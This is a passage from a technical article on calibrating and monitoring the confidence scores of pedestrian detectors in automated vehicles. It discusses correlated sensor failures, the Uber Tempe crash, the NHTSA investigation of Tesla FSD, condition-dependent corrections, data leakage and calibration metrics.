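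Engineers can model the dependence directly in this way, or they can discount the repeated evidence. The effective sample size used earlier for people in one image gives a rough discount. With a correlation of 0.5, three frames count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent ones. The odds become 1.5 to the power of 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.65. To estimate the correlation, engineers need labelled sequences rather than single images, and they may need a different value for each condition.

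### Sensors that fail together

The same arithmetic applies to a camera and a second sensor. Suppose each misses 10% of people, the camera has the easy and hard encounters described above, and the system reports a person whenever either sensor detects one.

| Weaknesses of the second sensor | People missed by both |
|---|---|
| The same hard encounters as the camera | 6.8% |
| Unrelated to the camera's | 1.0% |
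| Misses only 2% in the camera's hard encounters and 11% elsewhere | 0.4% |

All three sensors have the same average miss rate, but the first leaves almost 20 times as many people undetected as the last. Even a sensor that misses 30% of people would leave only 3% undetected if its misses were independent of the camera's. When choosing a second sensor for a known weakness, engineers should therefore look first at its miss rate in that condition. Lidar, which measures distance with its own laser light, is a natural candidate for darkness. Several networks that share one camera are a weaker remedy, because they all receive the same dark image.

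If two sensors each report a person with a score of 0.8 and the system treats the scores as independent, it calculates a combined probability of 0.94. But if rain causes the same false echo or reflection in both sensors, the combined probability should stay close to 0.8. Calibrating each sensor separately in rain does not show how often both are wrong at the same moment, so engineers need data that both sensors recorded together.

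### Checking for a person who disappears

Dependence between frames can also be useful. A pedestrian who was visible a tenth of a second ago is probably still there, so a box that suddenly vanishes is suspicious. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2024), in *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection*, based a check called c-flow on this idea. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the image has moved between two successive frames.

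When a pedestrian's box disappears, the software works out where it should be. It takes the upper left corner of the person's boxes in the previous five frames, extends their path to the current frame, and reuses the width and height of the last box. Two earlier detections are enough. It then takes the median horizontal flow inside each box and fits a straight line to these values over time. A sudden departure from the line suggests that something has changed, such as another object passing in front of the person. The final score is

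c-flow = σ(Δd / ε)

where Δd is the latest change in the length of the box's diagonal, ε is the total deviation from the line, and σ is the logistic function. Lyssenko and colleagues normalise Δd and ε first, and they intend a score near 0 to mark a likely miss. The formula alone would give 0.5 for a very large deviation, so the result depends heavily on that normalisation.

The test used a RetinaNet detector and 142 pedestrian tracks from Argoverse, a set of driving recordings. In 17 of the tracks, the detector missed a person or placed the box badly with less than two seconds to a possible collision. With a c-flow threshold of 0.1, the check flagged 88% of the misses in this period and at most 1% of the correct detections. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 100% of the misses in the last second, 94% in the second before it, and up to 2% of the correct detections.

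These figures used the labelled position of each missed person, which a vehicle does not have. In a separate comparison, scores from extrapolated boxes correlated at 0.83 with scores from labelled boxes and identified about 97% of the same misses. The results are promising, but 17 critical tracks is a very small sample. Lyssenko and colleagues compared missed people with detected people, but did not test how often c-flow raises an alarm when a person has walked out of view.

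The check also shares some of the detector's weaknesses, since both use the same camera. Of 35 correct detections with low c-flow scores, 12 showed distant people with hardly any visible motion and 9 showed partly hidden people. Because c-flow extrapolates from a person's earlier boxes, it can't help in the hard encounters where the detector misses the person from the first frame.

### Decision rules that tolerate single errors

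A vehicle can also make decisions that depend less on any single detection. Fränzle and Hein consider guard conditions, which are logical rules that must hold before a vehicle starts a risky manoeuvre. Before swerving, for example, the vehicle must find that its lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear. The rule refers to a grid of cells covering the road, and a classifier classifies the contents of each cell.

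Their example is a flat obstacle in an area of 15 cells. The classifier marks 85% of the cells covered by the obstacle as positive, but also 20% of empty cells. A rule that requires only one positive cell therefore reports an obstacle on an empty road with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 0.965. If every obstacle large enough to matter covers exactly six cells, a rule requiring six positive cells would give the same answer with a perfect classifier, but the two rules perform very differently at the actual error rates.

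| Positive cells required | False report on an empty road | One real obstacle found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The general method begins with a limit on how often the vehicle may wrongly start the manoeuvre. Among all the rules that would be equivalent with perfect perception, it selects the one that most often allows the manoeuvre when it is justified, while staying within the limit. Fränzle and Hein show that this rule can be found by solving an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Their software was unfinished when they published, so they report calculations but no road experiments.

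The calculations assume that errors in different cells are independent. If one reflection affected all 15 cells together, a rule requiring six positive cells would give a false report 20% of the time instead of 6.1%, and requiring more cells would not help. Fränzle and Hein acknowledge that neighbouring cells are likely to be dependent and leave this to future work. They also expect the benefit to grow exponentially on finer grids, which seems doubtful because smaller cells are closer together and more likely to share an error.

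A companion paper with the same main title, by Fränzle, Hagemann and colleagues (2023), proves a bound on the risk of a wrong decision under similar assumptions. The bound requires that, given the true contents of the scene, the labels are independent of one another and the error rate for each object stays within known limits regardless of what else is present. Fog can violate both assumptions if engineers use one set of rates for all weather. Separate rates for fog would remove the dependence that fog itself causes, but reflections and occlusion could still make the errors depend on one another.

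### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but never classified her as a pedestrian, so the crash was not a recalibration failure. This account differs from Brandão's description of the crash as a low-confidence pedestrian detection.

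The system used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but dropped that history whenever the object's class changed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
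| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The pedestrian was walking across the road the whole time, but whenever the system changed her class, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown this. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. Better calibrated scores for "vehicle" and "bicycle" would not have restored the discarded positions.

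Uber had also designed the system to hold back planned braking for one second when it detected an emergency, while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. A car at 45 miles per hour travels 20 metres in that time. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the delay took effect in Tempe.

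The system first placed the woman partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, too late for a full stop. It limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Under those limits, a car at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. If maximum braking could not prevent a collision, the system would only warn the operator and slow the car gradually.

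The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, which might have responded differently. After the crash, Uber made both Volvo systems available again and changed its path prediction to use the tracking history.

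## Recognising the condition while the system is running

A separate correction for night helps only if the vehicle applies it at night. In a test set, people have labelled the condition of each image, but on the road the vehicle has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong. In the day and night example, 60% of night boxes scored 0.8 are correct. If the vehicle mistakes night for day, it raises their score to 0.85, which is 25 points too high, compared with 20 points too high without any correction.

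Engineers can allow for some of these mistakes when they fit the maps by sorting the calibration boxes with the vehicle's own signal instead of human labels. Suppose 60% of night boxes and 85% of daytime boxes are correct, and one in ten of the boxes that the signal assigns to night came from daytime. The share correct in that group is then 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.625. A map fitted to those boxes gives 0.625, which is right on average as long as the signal keeps making the same mistakes. Such mixing affects rare conditions most, as Herd and colleagues found when they moved clear-day results into the foggy-dawn group.

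### Where the estimate comes from

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes internal monitors, which are part of the network, from external ones, which work independently of it. Even an external monitor can fail at the same time as the detector if both use the same camera.

| Source | Recognises | Typical mistakes | Fails together with the detector? |
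|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and map | Night, tunnels, street lighting | Dark storms, outdated maps | Rarely |
| Light sensor | Darkness | Low sun in the camera's view | Rarely in darkness, sometimes in glare |
| Rain sensor | Water on the windscreen | Fog, spray from other vehicles | Sometimes, if dirt covers the windscreen |
| Image classifier | Any condition it has learned | Glare, dirty lens | Often |
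| Anomaly score | Images unlike the training data | Unusual but harmless scenes | Often |

A vehicle can calculate the height of the sun from the time and its position, without using an image. A map can show where there are tunnels and street lighting, which lets the vehicle prepare for a tunnel before entering it. Neither method can detect fog, and ordinary light and rain sensors detect it poorly, so engineers will probably need an image classifier for that. Recognising fog from a whole image should be easier than finding a distant pedestrian in the same image, but glare or dirt on the lens can make both fail.

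When the image classifier and the detector fail in the same frames, the harm is greater than the classifier's average accuracy suggests. Suppose the classifier mistakes 10% of night frames for day, so the detector's boxes in those frames get the daytime score of 0.85. If 60% of those boxes are correct, as in other night frames, the score is 25 points too high. But if the classifier fails mainly where headlights dazzle the camera, and only 30% of the boxes there are correct, the score is 55 points too high.

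### The investigation into Tesla's system

A US investigation concerns this kind of shared failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs constant driver supervision. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

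According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants in the crashes reviewed, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses described more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor that should recognise poor visibility and the detector that should find vehicles therefore failed together, as one would expect when both depend on the same cameras. But investigators selected these cases because they ended in crashes, so the cases don't show how often FSD recognises glare in time.

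Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asked for much more detail, including which conditions the system cannot recognise, what confidence value triggers an alert, and how often two versions of the visibility classifier were right and wrong. It also asked how many of those versions' training and test examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. Reviewers of any per-condition correction would need similar information.

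Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but outsiders may learn little from them. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), and the defect remains an allegation.

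### Combining corrections when the condition is uncertain

A vehicle does not have to choose a single condition. It can weight the corrected score for each condition by the probability of that condition:

p = Σ P(condition) × p(correct | score, condition)

If there is a 30% chance that it is night, a box scored 0.8 gets a corrected confidence of 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.775. The probability of night has to be calibrated too. If the classifier outputs 5% when the true frequency is 30%, the corrected confidence is 0.84, which is more than six points too high.

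The rule also assumes that the signals used to estimate the condition reveal nothing more about whether a box is correct. With e for those signals, s for the score and c for the condition, the exact formula is

P(correct | s, e) = Σ P(c | s, e) × P(correct | s, c, e)

where the sum runs over the conditions. The simple rule leaves e out of the last term. This is reasonable if the vehicle is unsure whether it is in ordinary daylight or ordinary darkness. It is a poor assumption at dusk, when a classifier may report a 30% chance of night because the light really is in between. With a low sun in the camera, perhaps only half of the boxes are correct, but the weighted average can never fall below 0.60. Engineers should treat dusk as a condition of its own if they have enough data.

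The simple rule also leaves the score s out of the first term, although s can be evidence about the condition. If a score of 0.8 is half as common at night as by day, a box with that score lowers the probability of night from 30% to about 18%, and the weighted score becomes 0.81.

A tracker should combine the frames within each condition before averaging over the conditions. With the earlier formula for independent frames, three frames scored 0.8 each give a 99% probability that the object exists if it is day and 77% if it is night. The weighted average is 93%, assuming that the boxes do not change the 30% chance of night. Averaging first gives each frame a score of 0.775, and combining the three gives 98%, because that calculation treats the condition as if it could change from frame to frame.

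### Why the lowest score is not always cautious

Engineers may prefer to plan for the worst plausible condition. To keep missed detections within a limit, they would use the lowest threshold set for any plausible condition. The limit then holds if the true condition is among those considered, although false alarms may increase.

Choosing the lowest corrected score can have the opposite effect. Suppose a faint box that might contain a pedestrian has a raw score of 0.12. The example's offset maps correct this to 0.05 at night and 0.16 by day. The earlier threshold, which treats a miss as being as bad as ten false alarms, is 0.091, so a system that uses the lowest score discards the box. But if there is a 30% chance that it is night, the probability that the box contains a pedestrian is about 13%, and the system should keep it.

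The system should therefore compare the worst-case expected cost of each decision. Keeping the box has an expected cost of at most 0.95, at night, when the box is probably false, while discarding it can cost as much as 1.6 during the day. The system has to use the higher score to limit the worst cost.

When an obstacle detected on a motorway may be a phantom, the lower corrected score can be the cautious one, rather than the higher. Suppose the vehicle brakes hard only for objects with a corrected score of at least 0.7, because a lorry is close behind. A box with a raw score of 0.8 is corrected to 0.85 by day, which meets the threshold, but to 0.60 at night, which does not. Using the lower score protects the lorry driver and the car's occupants from unnecessary hard braking. It also puts a real pedestrian at greater risk, so it makes sense only if gentler braking would still avoid a collision.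 A planner that receives both scores can use the higher one to decide whether to start slowing down and the lower one to decide whether to brake hard.

Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed its evaluation of the braking because it found little demonstrated hazard to drivers. This gives some support for treating missed objects as a more serious error than false braking, at least in cars with a supervising driver. NHTSA has also asked Tesla whether its changes to prevent false braking in poor visibility affected the rate of missed detections.

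### Switching between conditions

If the vehicle switches maps whenever the probability of night crosses 50%, small changes in the estimate near that boundary can cause large changes in the scores. A box with a raw score of 0.8 jumps between 0.85 and 0.60 as the estimate moves between 48% and 52%, so with a threshold of 0.7, the object appears and disappears. The weighted average avoids this, because the same movement changes the score only from 0.73 to 0.72.

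A system that has to choose one map can use hysteresis, which means separate thresholds for switching in each direction. It might switch to the night map when the probability of night rises above 70% and back to the day map only when that probability falls below 30%. The score still jumps at each switch, but small fluctuations in the probability no longer cause repeated switching.

Engineers can also smooth the estimate over time. If r is the new estimate for a frame and q is the smoothed value, a common formula is

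q_new = (1 − a) × q_old + a × r

With a = 0.05, each frame contributes 5% of the new value of q. Smoothing removes brief errors but delays the response to a real change. If a car suddenly drives into fog and the classifier recognises the fog immediately, q takes 14 frames to rise from 0 to 50% and 45 frames to reach 90%. At 10 frames per second and a speed of 30 metres per second, the car travels 42 metres before q reaches 50% and 135 metres before it reaches 90%.

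Engineers could use a larger value of a, such as 0.5, when the car enters fog, which would bring q to 90% in four frames, or 12 metres. They could keep the smaller value for leaving fog, so that a brief clear patch doesn't restore the clear-weather scores. However, one frame wrongly classified as foggy could then slow the car for several seconds. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long after an obscurity first comes into view its system recognises it, alerts the driver and disengages.

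### Conditions without their own correction

A classifier trained on day, night, rain and fog has no category for a sandstorm. If its four probabilities must add up to 100%, it may report fog with near certainty. Engineers can add an "other" category with a default correction based on the known conditions. In the earlier partial pooling example, the share of correct boxes at one score varied across conditions around 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In a new poor-visibility condition, a box with that score would start with a corrected confidence of 0.60 and a plausible range of about 0.40 to 0.80, provided that the condition resembles the known ones. That range is wide enough to be a good reason to slow down or hand control to the driver.

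Another way to prepare for unknown conditions is to fit the correction to deliberately degraded images. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues did this in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021). They added random noise to the calibration images at ten strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy fell in even steps to the level of guessing. They then fitted ordinary recalibration maps using these images and tested the maps on other kinds of degradation, such as rotation and blur.

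For a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, noisy calibration images reduced the average error of isotonic regression from 0.142 to 0.037. The effect on temperature scaling was less consistent. The error fell for five of the seven ImageNet networks, barely changed for ResNet50 and rose from 0.045 to 0.093 for VGG19. The method also produces only one map, so a score of 0.8 gets the same correction in a clear image as in a badly degraded one.

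In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead let the correction depend on how unusual the current images look. They used a DonkeyCar, a small robot race car, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. A network predicted from one camera image whether the car would still be safely near the middle of the track up to 50 frames later. The score was the probability of staying safe, so the experiment did not test an object detector.

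To measure how unusual the images were, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it had seen only normal driving, it reconstructed unfamiliar images poorly. Mao and colleagues averaged the reconstruction error over 100 frames and scaled it to a perceptual score ρ. This score is 0 at or below the normal average and reaches 1 at two standard deviations above it. They calculated a second score, δ, from the steering commands and the uncertainty of a model that predicts how the scene will change. Both scores raise the temperature:

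T = T₀ × exp(w₁ρ + w₂δ)

Here T₀ is the ordinary temperature for the chosen prediction distance, and w₁ and w₂ are non-negative fitted weights. The more unusual the images or the steering, the closer the corrected score moves to 0.5. Before this correction, the method averages the network's predictions for the original image and eight slightly altered copies.

Mao and colleagues fitted the weights to normal and artificially corrupted data, then tested the method on 22,253 frames from the real car with four other kinds of anomaly. Two of these darkened or blurred the image. The third added noise to the steering and throttle commands ("bias"), and the fourth delayed and froze the camera feed ("latency"). The table gives the calibration errors.

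| Method | Dark | Blur | Bias | Latency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Averaging over altered copies only | 0.253 | 0.114 | 0.121 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Averaging and ρ | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
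| Averaging, ρ and δ | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The full method reduced the mean error by 37% compared with density-aware calibration, an earlier method that raises the temperature when an image's features are far from those of the calibration data. The steering-based score δ did not significantly improve calibration. Steering faults soon moved the car to places where the camera image looked unusual, so ρ detected most of these faults too.

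These are large improvements, but the corrected scores still had an average error of more than 11 points. On normal images the error was 0.121. Mao and colleagues do not give the uncorrected figure, so it is unclear whether the method helps or harms in ordinary driving. The correction also can't restore the network's lost ability to tell safe situations from unsafe ones. In darkness, the network's predictions 50 frames ahead ranked safe frames above unsafe ones only 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

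Averaging over 100 frames also delays the response. If the reconstruction error rises suddenly by four standard deviations, ρ takes about 50 frames to reach 1, or five seconds at 10 frames per second. The correction responds faster to more severe anomalies, so after a rise of 20 standard deviations, ρ reaches 1 in only about 10 frames.

Applying the method to an object detector would require another change, such as moving scores towards the average share of correct boxes instead of 0.5. About half of the normal frames were safe, so 0.5 was a sensible score for "don't know". But most of a detector's boxes are false, so moving their scores towards 0.5 would produce many false alarms. At a temperature of 2, for example, a box's score would rise from 0.02 to 0.125 and pass the threshold of 0.091.

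An anomaly score also does not directly measure the chance of an error. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so they recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions. For example, an unfamiliar billboard can raise the reconstruction error without affecting the detector, while pedestrians in winter clothes may barely change the reconstruction error even though a detector trained on summer data misses them.

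### Differences within one condition

Even if the vehicle recognises fog correctly, its images may differ from the calibration data because the fog is denser, the streetlights are different or the manufacturer has changed the camera. Suppose 75% of the boxes scored 0.8 are correct in thin fog and 40% in dense fog. If 80% of these boxes in the calibration data come from thin fog, the fog map corrects 0.8 to 0.68. In a region where 60% of such boxes come from dense fog, only 54% are correct, so the corrected score is 14 points too high.

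Engineers can use visibility in metres as an input to the map instead of a yes-or-no label for fog. They can also reweight the calibration data to match the new region. The weight for each kind of fog is its share in the new region divided by its share in the calibration data. This gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for thin fog and 0.6/0.2 = 3 for dense fog. The weighted share of correct boxes is then 0.54, the correct value for the new region. Estimating these weights requires images from the new region but no labelled pedestrians.

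Weighted conformal methods apply the same idea to the limit on missed objects. With a weight wᵢ for calibration image i and w for the new image, the earlier condition on the miss rates Lᵢ(τ) becomes

(Σ wᵢLᵢ(τ) + w) / (Σ wᵢ + w) ≤ α

The expected miss rate in the new region is then at most α if the weights are correct and the detector performs the same as before at each level of visibility. A new camera could violate the second condition even if the fog is identical. The guarantee is also an average over all the fog in the region, so the miss rate in dense fog can still exceed α.

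Reweighting also makes the calibration data less informative. With 160 images in thin fog and 40 in dense fog, these weights give an effective sample size of (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² = 100, half the actual number. If the calibration data contain no dense fog, its weight would have to be infinite, and the method cannot provide a threshold for that condition. The vehicle must then use the default for unfamiliar conditions until engineers collect and label images in dense fog.

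## Testing whether a correction works

Engineers need new data to test whether a correction works. The boxes that revealed the weakness cannot show this, because the correction was fitted to them. A logistic map with an offset always makes the average corrected score equal to the share of correct boxes in its fitting data. In the day and night example, it turns 0.8 into 0.60 because 120 of the 200 night boxes were correct. If 70% of such boxes are correct on later drives, the corrected score will be 0.10 too low, but the original 200 boxes will still show a gap of zero.

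### Separate data for each step

Engineers make choices at several points, and each choice adapts the correction to the data behind it.

| Data | Use | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Search set | Find groups with unusual errors | Reporting the gap found here as its true size |
| Fitting set | Fit the maps | Reusing drives from the search set |
| Selection set | Compare map shapes, choose the threshold | Reporting the best result of many attempts |
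| Test set | Measure the finished system | Adjusting the map after seeing the result |

Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, followed a strict version of this scheme. They left a Faster R-CNN detector unchanged and trained a second model to re-score its candidate boxes, using 100 features such as class probabilities, box shape and overlap with the detector's final output. They fitted the model on 1,024 crowd images, chose thresholds on another 512 and used 256 for development. For one of their final tests, on 319 further images, they fixed all twelve methods and the main comparisons before evaluating the annotations.

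Few teams have that many images of fog. With fewer images, engineers can split the data into two halves, fit a map on each and score each half with the map from the other. Zhou and Jia used this approach when choosing thresholds. No map is tested on the data used to fit it, but engineers still need a separate test set if they use the results to choose between maps.

Each drive should go entirely into one set, because randomly assigning individual frames would put near copies of the fitting data in the test set. Two frames a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian in the same light. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment in which leaked images were added in steps to a clean split of a driving dataset. The detector's mAP and F1 score rose by more than 12% at each of the first two steps.

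Even separate drives can overlap if they follow the same streets. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of test scenes in a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained the same models on a new split that kept places apart, then compared both versions on scenes that neither version had trained on. On a 100-point driving score, the models with sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower without the overlap, while a model with no sensors lost only 1.5. One planner lost 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 elsewhere. The study tested planners, but a detector could also learn the lamp posts and shop windows along a familiar route, and would then raise unusually few false alarms there.

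Engineers do not always notice such leaks. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten practitioners at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* and found that the practitioners usually detected leakage through suspicious results rather than dedicated tools. A test set can also leak through repeated use. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) recommends withholding the test set from developers altogether, because each evaluation reveals some information about it.

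### Why the worst group looks worse than it is

Suppose a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.8, and engineers sort them into 20 groups of 50 by weather, street type and so on. Suppose also that the true share of correct boxes is 80% in every group, so there is no weakness to find. The observed shares will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points, and the engineers will naturally look at the lowest.

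| Number of groups, 50 boxes each | Expected share correct in the worst group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 20 | 69% |
| 100 | 65% |

Suppose a classifier gives every box a score of 0.80 and is correct on 80% of boxes in each of 20 groups. If each group is tested on 50 boxes, the worst will show about 69% correct by chance. A correction fitted to that group lowers its scores to about 0.69 and, on the same 50 boxes, appears to remove an error of 11 points. On new boxes from that group, 80% are correct, so the correction has created an error of 11 points. Picking the worst group also exaggerates real weaknesses, so a correction fitted to them overshoots. Larger groups reduce the problem. With 500 boxes in each group, the worst would show about 77%.

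Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied the related problem of measuring how much groups differ. The variance between measured group accuracies is, on average,

measured variance = true variance + average of p(1 − p)/n

where p is a group's true accuracy and n its size. They simulated 100 groups of 50, all with a true accuracy of 80%. The second term is then 0.0032, which corresponds to a spread of 5.7 points between groups that do not differ at all. Subtracting an estimate of that term removes the bias. Lum and colleagues also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times, never contained the true value of zero in 1,000 simulated datasets. Resampling adds the chance variation a second time, so the intervals need a second subtraction, which raised their coverage to 99.7%.

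The corrected spread is useful for partial pooling, where the spread determines how far to pull a group's estimate towards the wider average. In the example, the uncorrected spread of 5.7 points would give that average the weight of 49 imaginary boxes. The worst group's estimate would move from 0.69 to 0.74, leaving about half of the overshoot. The corrected spread would be close to zero, so it would pull the estimate almost all the way to 0.80.

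Searches without labels examine many possible groups, so they are especially prone to this error. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), the accuracy of a model that predicts an enlarged heart ranged from 61% to 92% across the patient groups an algorithm discovered. But only one group differed significantly in AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. Some of the range in accuracy may reflect differences in how common the condition was in each group.

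Statisticians can also estimate the selection bias and subtract it, but this is a poor substitute for fresh data. *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that the bias is largest with small samples, noisy data and close competitors, and that aggressive corrections can overshoot in those cases. The corrected estimate also remains uncertain. In *Assessing the Most Vulnerable Subgroup to Type II Diabetes* (2022), a correction of this kind reduced one subgroup's estimated treatment effect from 0.11 to 0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.27.

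### How many detections a test needs

To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d with 95% confidence, engineers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent detections. For boxes that are correct 60% of the time and a margin of 5 points, this gives 369. That covers one score band in one condition. Five bands in each of four conditions would need about 7,400 detections if the proportions were similar. Near a threshold of 0.091, a margin of 5 points would be too loose to be useful, and a margin of 2 points takes about 800 boxes.

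Requiring independent detections greatly increases the number of boxes needed. Suppose each pedestrian appears in 30 successive frames, and the correlation between frames is 0.9. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, it then takes about 10,000 boxes, from 333 different pedestrians, to equal 369 independent detections. Engineers should count pedestrians and drives, because more frames of the same person add almost no information.

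Rare conditions make random collection impractical. If fog accounts for 0.5% of boxes, engineers would need about 74,000 boxes in one score band to get 369 from fog. It makes more sense to record in fog on purpose and then weight the results by how often fog occurs.

A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n. Three hundred encounters without a missed pedestrian therefore support a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. The dawn and dusk fog group in *CUBICS* had only 22 people, so even detecting all of them would have been compatible with a miss rate of almost 13%.

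Each trial should be a whole encounter, scored by whether the system detected the person in time to brake. If a vehicle meets a pedestrian in dense fog once in every 100 hours of driving, 3,000 encounters take 300,000 hours, or 300 days for 100 vehicles driving ten hours a day. With n encounters, a single miss raises the 95% upper bound on the miss rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so reaching the same bound takes over 50% more encounters. For most rare conditions, a road test can rule out a badly wrong correction, but it cannot establish a very low miss rate.

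### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | Sensitive to | Insensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between score and frequency | Ranking, missed objects, errors that cancel within a bin |
| Brier score | Calibration and ranking | Objects without a box, rare groups |
| Worst-group error | A weakness in any listed group | Groups nobody listed |
| Gap near the threshold | Score errors that change decisions | Score errors elsewhere, which can still mislead a tracker |
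| Misses and false alarms at the threshold | The decisions themselves | Score errors that leave decisions unchanged |

The expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose that boxes scored 0.71 are correct 65% of the time, and an equal number scored 0.79 are correct 85% of the time. In a bin from 0.7 to 0.8, the average score and the accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured gap is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning the scores never raises their true calibration error and often lowers it. They applied logistic scaling to an ImageNet classifier, using 20,000 images to fit the scaling, 5,000 to choose the bins and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the error seemed to be about 0.02, but finer bins showed it was at least twice that.

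Finer bins bring the opposite problem in small samples. If 80% of the boxes in a perfectly calibrated bin are correct, a sample of 50 shows an average gap of 4.5 points by chance alone, compared with 0.45 points for a sample of 5,000. Fog will therefore look worse calibrated than daylight simply because there is less of it. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the expected chance contribution from each bin's squared gap:

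(s − ȳ)² − ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1)

Here s is the score, ȳ the share correct and n the number of boxes in the bin. Suppose the corrected night score is 0.60 and 66% of the test boxes are correct. With 50 boxes, the estimate is slightly negative, so the gap could easily be chance. With 500 boxes, it is 0.0032, which corresponds to a real error of 5.6 points. The estimator assumes that every box in the bin has the same score, so it works best if the correction outputs a limited number of values.

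A measure that ignores the condition can also rank corrections in the wrong order. In an example from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, ordinary calibration error was lower for a single map (1.1%) than for one that also used the position of the box (2.2%). Ordinary calibration error averages over positions, which hides errors that depend on them. Engineers should calculate the error within each condition and report the worst result with its sample size. When there are many groups, the worst result is biased and tends to make the correction look worse than it is.

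The Brier score, the mean squared error used in earlier examples, worsens when a map destroys useful distinctions. For example, one set of night boxes might be scored 0.9 with 84% correct, and an equally large set scored 0.5 with 36% correct. A map that gives every box 0.60 reduces the calibration error from 0.10 to zero but raises the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.240. A map that returns 0.84 for the first set and 0.36 for the second also removes the calibration error, and it lowers the Brier score to 0.182. *CalArena* (2026) recommends scores like the Brier score for comparing recalibration methods. A map applied to the score alone cannot add information, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

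### Better calibration, more missed pedestrians

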